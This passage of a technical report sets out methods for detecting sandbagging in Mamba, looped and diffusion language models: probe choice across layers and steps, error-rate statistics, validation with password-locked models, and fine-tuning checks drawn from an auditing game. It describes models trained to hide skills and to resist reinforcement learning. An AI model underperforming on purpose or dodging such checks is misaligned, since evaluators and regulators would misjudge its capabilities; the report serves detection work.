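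The absence of a signal doesn't rule out sandbagging either, because a locked model that imitates a weaker one may never compute the right answer.

### A procedure for probing across steps

No one appears to have tested the following procedure on a sandbagging model. It combines the precautions that these studies suggest.

1. Fix the number of loops or denoising steps, the answer length and the random seed. For a diffusion model, also fix the rule that decides which positions to fill first.
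2. Record the residual stream at every layer and step. For a 256-token answer from LLaDA with 64 denoising steps, this takes about 4.3 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. Averaging over the answer tokens at each layer and step reduces it to 17 megabytes. Keep separate averages for masked and filled positions.
3. Scale each token's vector to the same length before averaging. Then subtract the training average for that layer and step.
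4. At each layer, train one probe per step and one pooled probe on all steps. Keep every step from the same example in the same data split, or the probe will see near copies of its test examples during training.
5. Test each probe at every step.
6. Train a small neural network on the same data, and another on shuffled labels to check for overfitting.
7. Choose the layer, step and type of probe on one set of examples, set the threshold on a second and report the results on a third.

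| Pattern | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Each probe works only at its own step | The direction changes between steps | Use a separate probe for each step |
| Probes from late loops work at all late loops | The states have settled | Use one pooled probe for those loops |
| AUROC stays high but false alarms increase | The direction still works but the scores have shifted | Set a threshold for each step |
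| The neural network works and the linear probe fails | The signal is nonlinear, or the network has found a shortcut | Test both on a benign control |
| Detection starts only when the answer is nearly complete | The probe may be reading the words | Compare it with a classifier that sees only the text |

### Choosing among 132 places in Huginn

At 32 loops, Huginn offers

2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132

combinations of layer and step. Suppose an evaluator tests a probe at each one on 50 honest and 50 deceptive answers, and none of the probes detects anything. Each AUROC would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If the results were independent, the best of the 132 would still average about 65%, which looks like a modest success.

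False alarms increase even faster if the evaluator runs all the probes and trusts whichever one fires. With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each probe, the chance that at least one flags an honest answer is

1 − 0.99¹³² ≈ 73%

The true figure would be lower because nearby loops have similar activations. If Huginn's states stopped changing after ten loops, there would be about 44 distinct places to probe, and the chance would be at most about 36% under the same independence assumption. A 64-step LLaDA run has more places to probe, with 2,048 combinations of layer and step.

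The code study shows that the choice of layer can be unstable. Miglani and colleagues picked the best layer using the same scores they reported, which tends to inflate the result. When they recalculated the scores for all six models, the best layer changed in five.

An evaluator who wants to use all 132 probes can standardize their scores, take the highest score for each ordinary chat, and set the threshold so that only 1% of these maximums exceed it. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 1% on similar chats, however strongly the probes are correlated. But the threshold is higher than it would be for a single probe, so this method will miss some sandbagging that one well-chosen probe would catch.

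## Judging a result: controls, fine-tuning checks and error rates

A regulator can conclude little from a finding of no sandbagging in a Mamba, looped or diffusion model unless the evaluator also ran the detector on models already known to be sandbagging or not.

### What the report has to include

At a minimum, the regulator should look for four things:

1. A password-locked model of the same architecture that the detector caught.
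2. A benign control that the detector cleared. Its training should have changed the same weights as the lock, because a probe can respond to fine-tuning of any kind.
3. The same measurements on the untouched base model from which the evaluator built the other two.
4. Thresholds that the evaluator wrote down before testing the suspect model.

The base model shows how much an honest model improves under the same treatment. Taylor and colleagues compared noise results across tests for Cedar and Oak and found that the improvement ratio rose with the gap between the model's score and the original Llama's (correlation 0.74). The pattern looked much the same whether or not the models had their passwords, so noise seemed to measure how far a model had fallen below its original, whatever the reason.

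Similarly, the gains from different system prompts separated sandbagging from honest performance only after the original model's gains from the same prompts were subtracted. A model suspected of sandbagging in real use usually has no honest original to compare with, so the base-model comparison has to come from the validation models.

Fixing thresholds beforehand matters because some honest models improve for no obvious reason. In the first phase of the auditing game, the team looking for sandbaggers tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, which they expected to help only a sandbagger. Unrelated prompts also helped harmless models. The team never found a principled cut-off and flagged all three harmless models.

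Knowing the answers also makes it easier to find a method that appears to work. Taylor and colleagues warn that techniques they tried only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, might not have helped the team win. A colleague should therefore relabel the validation models and withhold the key until the evaluator has committed to a verdict on each one.

### What ten out of ten proves

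Suppose the detector caught all ten of the evaluator's locked models. If its true detection rate is p, the chance of this is p¹⁰. The lowest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

Ten detections out of ten therefore show only that the detection rate exceeds 74%. To claim a rate above 95%, the evaluator needs 59 out of 59 or 92 out of 93.

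If the detector also cleared ten out of ten benign models, the same calculation puts its false-alarm rate below 26%. At these limits, 26% of sandbagging models and 74% of honest ones would pass the test. For a suspect with a 20% initial probability of sandbagging, a negative result gives

(0.20 × 0.26) / (0.20 × 0.26 + 0.80 × 0.74) ≈ 8%

This is the worst case within the two limits. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

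| Locked models caught | Benign models cleared | Detection rate at least | False-alarm rate at most | 20% suspicion after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 55% | 45% | 17% |
| 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 61% | 26% | 12% |
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 74% | 26% | 8% |
| 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 86% | 14% | 4% |
| 59 of 59 | 59 of 59 | 95% | 5% | 1% |

A positive result needs more validation than a negative one. If a test made no errors on ten sandbagging models and ten non-sandbagging models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and a positive result might raise the probability of sandbagging from 20% to only 42%. With 59 models of each kind, the probability would rise to at least 83%.

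These limits apply only if the evaluator chose the noise level, layer and threshold using other models. The sample size is the number of models tested, so asking one locked model a thousand questions still tests only one lock.

Building dozens of locked models is feasible. Tan and colleagues made 48 from three base models, using three kinds of training with five random seeds each, plus one prompted version of each base model. If the 48 were independent, catching all of them would put the detection rate above 94%. But models that differ only in their seed may all be caught or all be missed. If the 48 amounted to only 12 cases, one for each combination of base model and lock type, the lower limit would be 78%. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore vary the type of lock before adding seeds.

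Some evaluators will run several detectors and flag a model if any of them fires. Because false alarms add up, they should validate the combined rule as if it were a single detector.

### If the suspect differs from the locked models

The calculation so far assumes that the suspect, if it is sandbagging, resembles the locked models. Suppose there is only a 50% chance of this, and the detector never catches a sandbagging model that doesn't resemble them. The lowest plausible detection rate then falls from 74% to 37%, and a negative result lowers the probability of sandbagging only from 20% to about 18%.

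More locked models of the same kind would help only a little. Even a detector that caught every familiar lock and never raised a false alarm would miss half of the sandbagging models, leaving a suspicion of 11%. To lower it further, the evaluator would need evidence about other kinds of sandbagging, which could come from building narrow locks as well as broad ones, putting them in different weights and training some models on deliberate mistakes.

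Success on many locked models can also make a narrower failure easy to miss. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that edits a model's activations. The method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. But on models locked for code generation, results varied by model, and a general-purpose Qwen3-4B recovered little and became less fluent. It is still unknown whether the method works on sandbagging that nobody trained into a model.

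### Fine-tuning as a check

Fine-tuning requires less knowledge of a model's internals than noise injection or probing. The evaluator trains the suspected model on a few correct answers and reruns the test. The evaluator doesn't need to know where the model stores a password, which layer to read or how much noise each part can tolerate.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few good demonstrations were usually enough to unlock their transformers. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition maths, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is one letter, required a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest the difference arises because long answers contain more information and are harder to memorize.

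When trained on weak demonstrations from Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own scores with the password, however many examples they saw. In two of four tasks, even training on the weak model's answers slightly raised the score, so a small gain can come from the training itself rather than from the quality of the demonstrations.

Fine-tuning has also worked on password-locked models where other methods failed. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues strengthened the locks with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal representations and was also used by Niyigaba and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues report that steering failed on these models but fine-tuning still recovered the hidden skills.

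### One demonstration in the auditing game

The team in the auditing game could train the models in the second phase. For each test, it looked for a question that Claude Opus 4 reliably got right and the suspect reliably got wrong, then trained the suspect on a single solution to that question for up to 64 passes. It checked the score at several points and kept the best. The table includes some results that Taylor and colleagues obtained after the game.

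| Model and test | Sandbagging? | Before | After one demonstration | With password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, capture the flag | Yes | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Cedar, capture the flag | Yes | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | Yes | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | Slightly | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, capture the flag | No | 57% | 63% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIG-Bench Hard | No | 61% | 71% | – |
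| Baobab, GPQA Diamond | No | 55% | 65% | – |
| Baobab, tic-tac-toe | No | 28% | 98% | – |

Training on one demonstration restored full performance in both sandbaggers, and the team raised its estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's capture-the-flag tasks and still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Oak gained about 35 points from the demonstration but only 13 from its password. The original Llama rose from 57% to 63% after the same training, finishing almost exactly where Oak did. Oak's gain is consistent with about 13 points from unlocking, 16 from skill that the password did not restore and 7 from ordinary improvement. An evaluator who attributed all 35 points to sandbagging would greatly overestimate it.

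The team remained suspicious of Baobab, a harmless model, because it gained 10 points. Its gain on tic-tac-toe was far larger, but the opponent in that test always plays the same way, so a model can win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Evaluators should avoid tests that a model can pass by repeating one example.

Excluding tic-tac-toe, a threshold of 15 points would separate the sandbagging rows in the table from the honest ones. But this threshold is based on those same results, and catching two sandbaggers out of two shows only that the detection rate exceeds 22%.

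To make a safety decision, the regulator may not need to know why the score rose. A model that scores 64% after one demonstration can easily be brought to that level, whether it was sandbagging or only needed better instructions. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test task before relying on a low score.

### Demonstrations from another task

An evaluator who has no demonstrations for a dangerous task might use demonstrations from a harmless one. This worked on Cedar, which sandbagged on many tests; one science answer raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. But it failed on Oak, which sandbagged only on capture the flag. A reasoning example raised Oak's reasoning score by 7 points and left its capture-the-flag score unchanged.

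Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking transferred well between subjects, and even between programming and maths, but their models were locked on both the training task and the test task. Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations from a task it already performs honestly may not change its answers on other tasks. A model that sandbags only on some tasks could therefore pass this check easily.

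Honest models can also improve on a task they were not trained on. Training on one programming example raised Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning score by about 10 points, as much as training on a reasoning example did. So whether a model improves on another task is only weak evidence for or against sandbagging.

### When there are no good demonstrations

Good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended research, or for tasks where the model is better than any available expert. Evaluators can use reinforcement learning instead if they can still recognize a good answer. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model answer 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers and repeated this 50 times. This training recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining bugs.

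The method failed in maths, where the locked model imitated a very weak one and produced too few correct answers to learn from. If a model is right once in 1,000 tries, a round of 640 answers will contain a correct one less than half the time. A sandbagging model could create the same problem deliberately. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while keeping their performance on related ones.

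Combining the two kinds of training may work better. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) first trained locked and prompted sandbaggers on a weaker model's work, then used the weaker model to grade their answers during reinforcement learning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this recovered almost all of the hidden performance.

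### Fine-tuning and noise on a locked hybrid

Finke and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence from a model that isn't a pure transformer. They locked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a hybrid model. According to *Architectural Comparison*, a user's post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 30 of its 40 layers are gated-delta layers. The locked model reported easy security flaws in code but withheld the hard ones, which the much smaller Qwen3-8B usually missed. The table gives the share of hard flaws that each model reported.

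| Treatment | Password-locked model | Untouched base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 71.2% |
| Weight noise | 3.3% | 75.2% |
| 64 training steps on ordinary chats | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| 2 training steps on Qwen3-8B's answers about hard flaws | 61.4% | 23.5% |

Two training steps on demonstrations from Qwen3-8B recovered most of the hidden skill. Qwen3-8B finds only about 8% of these flaws, so most of its demonstrations must have been wrong. Apparently they did not have to be correct to break this lock.

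The same training badly damaged the honest base model. After 64 steps on ordinary chats, the two models performed about equally well, which suggests that the training had removed the lock and more than half of the skill. The fair comparison for the locked model's 31% is therefore with a base model that has had the same training. Comparing it with the base model's original 71% could lead someone to conclude wrongly that much of the locked model's skill was still hidden.

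The noise test by Finke and colleagues is one of the few on sandbagging models outside the transformer family, but it is weak evidence about whether the method works on hybrids. They scaled the noise to 1% of the size of each weight matrix. The base model got no worse, so the noise was probably too weak to disrupt much. The locked model went from about one correct answer in 153 to five. The improvement ratio of about 5 would suggest a clear detection if it didn't rest on only four extra correct answers.

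Finke and colleagues also trained a version of the model to resist elicitation. It reported fewer than 8% of the hard flaws under every treatment at the standard training length, but much longer training ended the sandbagging. A model that does not improve after a short fine-tune could therefore still be sandbagging.

### What fine-tuning needs from the architecture

Fine-tuning usually needs gradients, which give the direction in which to change each weight. Some fast software for recurrent layers can run a model but not train it. In a looped model, the gradients have to pass back through every loop, which takes a lot of memory in a model like Huginn. Computing them for only the last few loops would take less, but the evaluator would need to check that fine-tuning this way still unlocks a known sandbagger. Without gradients, an evaluator could use the noise-based training that Sarkar and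 colleagues applied to RWKV-7.

The training objective has to match how the model generates text. State-space, hybrid and most looped language models can be trained to predict the next token of a demonstration, as transformers are. A diffusion model has to be trained to fill in masked words in the answer instead, as it is for locking. Each pass can mask different words, so one demonstration can provide many training examples.

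The evaluator also has to choose where to attach the adapter. In Mamba, the input and output projections are a sensible choice because they worked best in ordinary fine-tuning. The adapter may not need to reach the weights that contain the lock, because changing how later layers use the information might be enough. In a looped model, an adapter on the shared block changes every loop, so a learning rate that suits a transformer may be too high.

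Taylor and colleagues adjusted the learning rate by hand until the model reliably solved the demonstrated question about halfway through the 64 passes. This method should carry over to other architectures. If a model never learns the demonstrated question, the training has not worked, and a flat test score is not evidence for or against sandbagging.

The hybrid result shows that a very small fine-tune can unlock a model made mostly of gated-delta layers. It does not show that those layers responded to the training, because changes in the ten attention layers may account for the unlocking. Mamba learns well through adapters, but the fine-tuning studies described earlier used full training sets, not one or two demonstrations. Before testing a suspect Mamba model, an evaluator should find out how many demonstrations it takes to unlock one known to be locked, perhaps trying one, four and sixteen.

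### Reading the three checks together

The table below assumes that each check flagged locked models and did not flag benign controls of the same architecture. "Up" and "gain" mean an improvement larger than the threshold the evaluator set using those controls.

| Noise | Probe | Fine-tuning | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | High | Gain | Sandbagging is the leading explanation | Treat the fine-tuned score as the model's ability and investigate how the sandbagging arose |
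| Up | High | None | Sandbagging that resists training, or training that failed | Check that the model learned the demonstration, then try better demonstrations or longer training |
| Up | Low | Gain | An honest model that needed better instructions, or a sandbagger that the probe misses | Mark answers leniently, improve the prompt and see whether the gains remain |
| Up | Low | None | A lucky noise draw or a formatting problem | Rescore the best noisy copies on new questions and try random biases on the output scores |
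| Flat | High | Gain | Sandbagging that noise does not disrupt, or an honest model with an unusual writing style | Find the words that raise the probe's score and repeat the test without them |
| Flat | High | None | A false alarm from the probe, or sandbagging that resists training | Use more varied baseline chats, then try other demonstrations |
| Flat | Low | Gain | Ordinary room for improvement, or a narrow lock like Oak's | Compare the gain with that of an honest model after the same training, and use the higher score for safety decisions |
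| Flat | Low | None | The model probably lacks the skill, if the locked models resemble the suspect | Report the number of validation models and the remaining probability of sandbagging |
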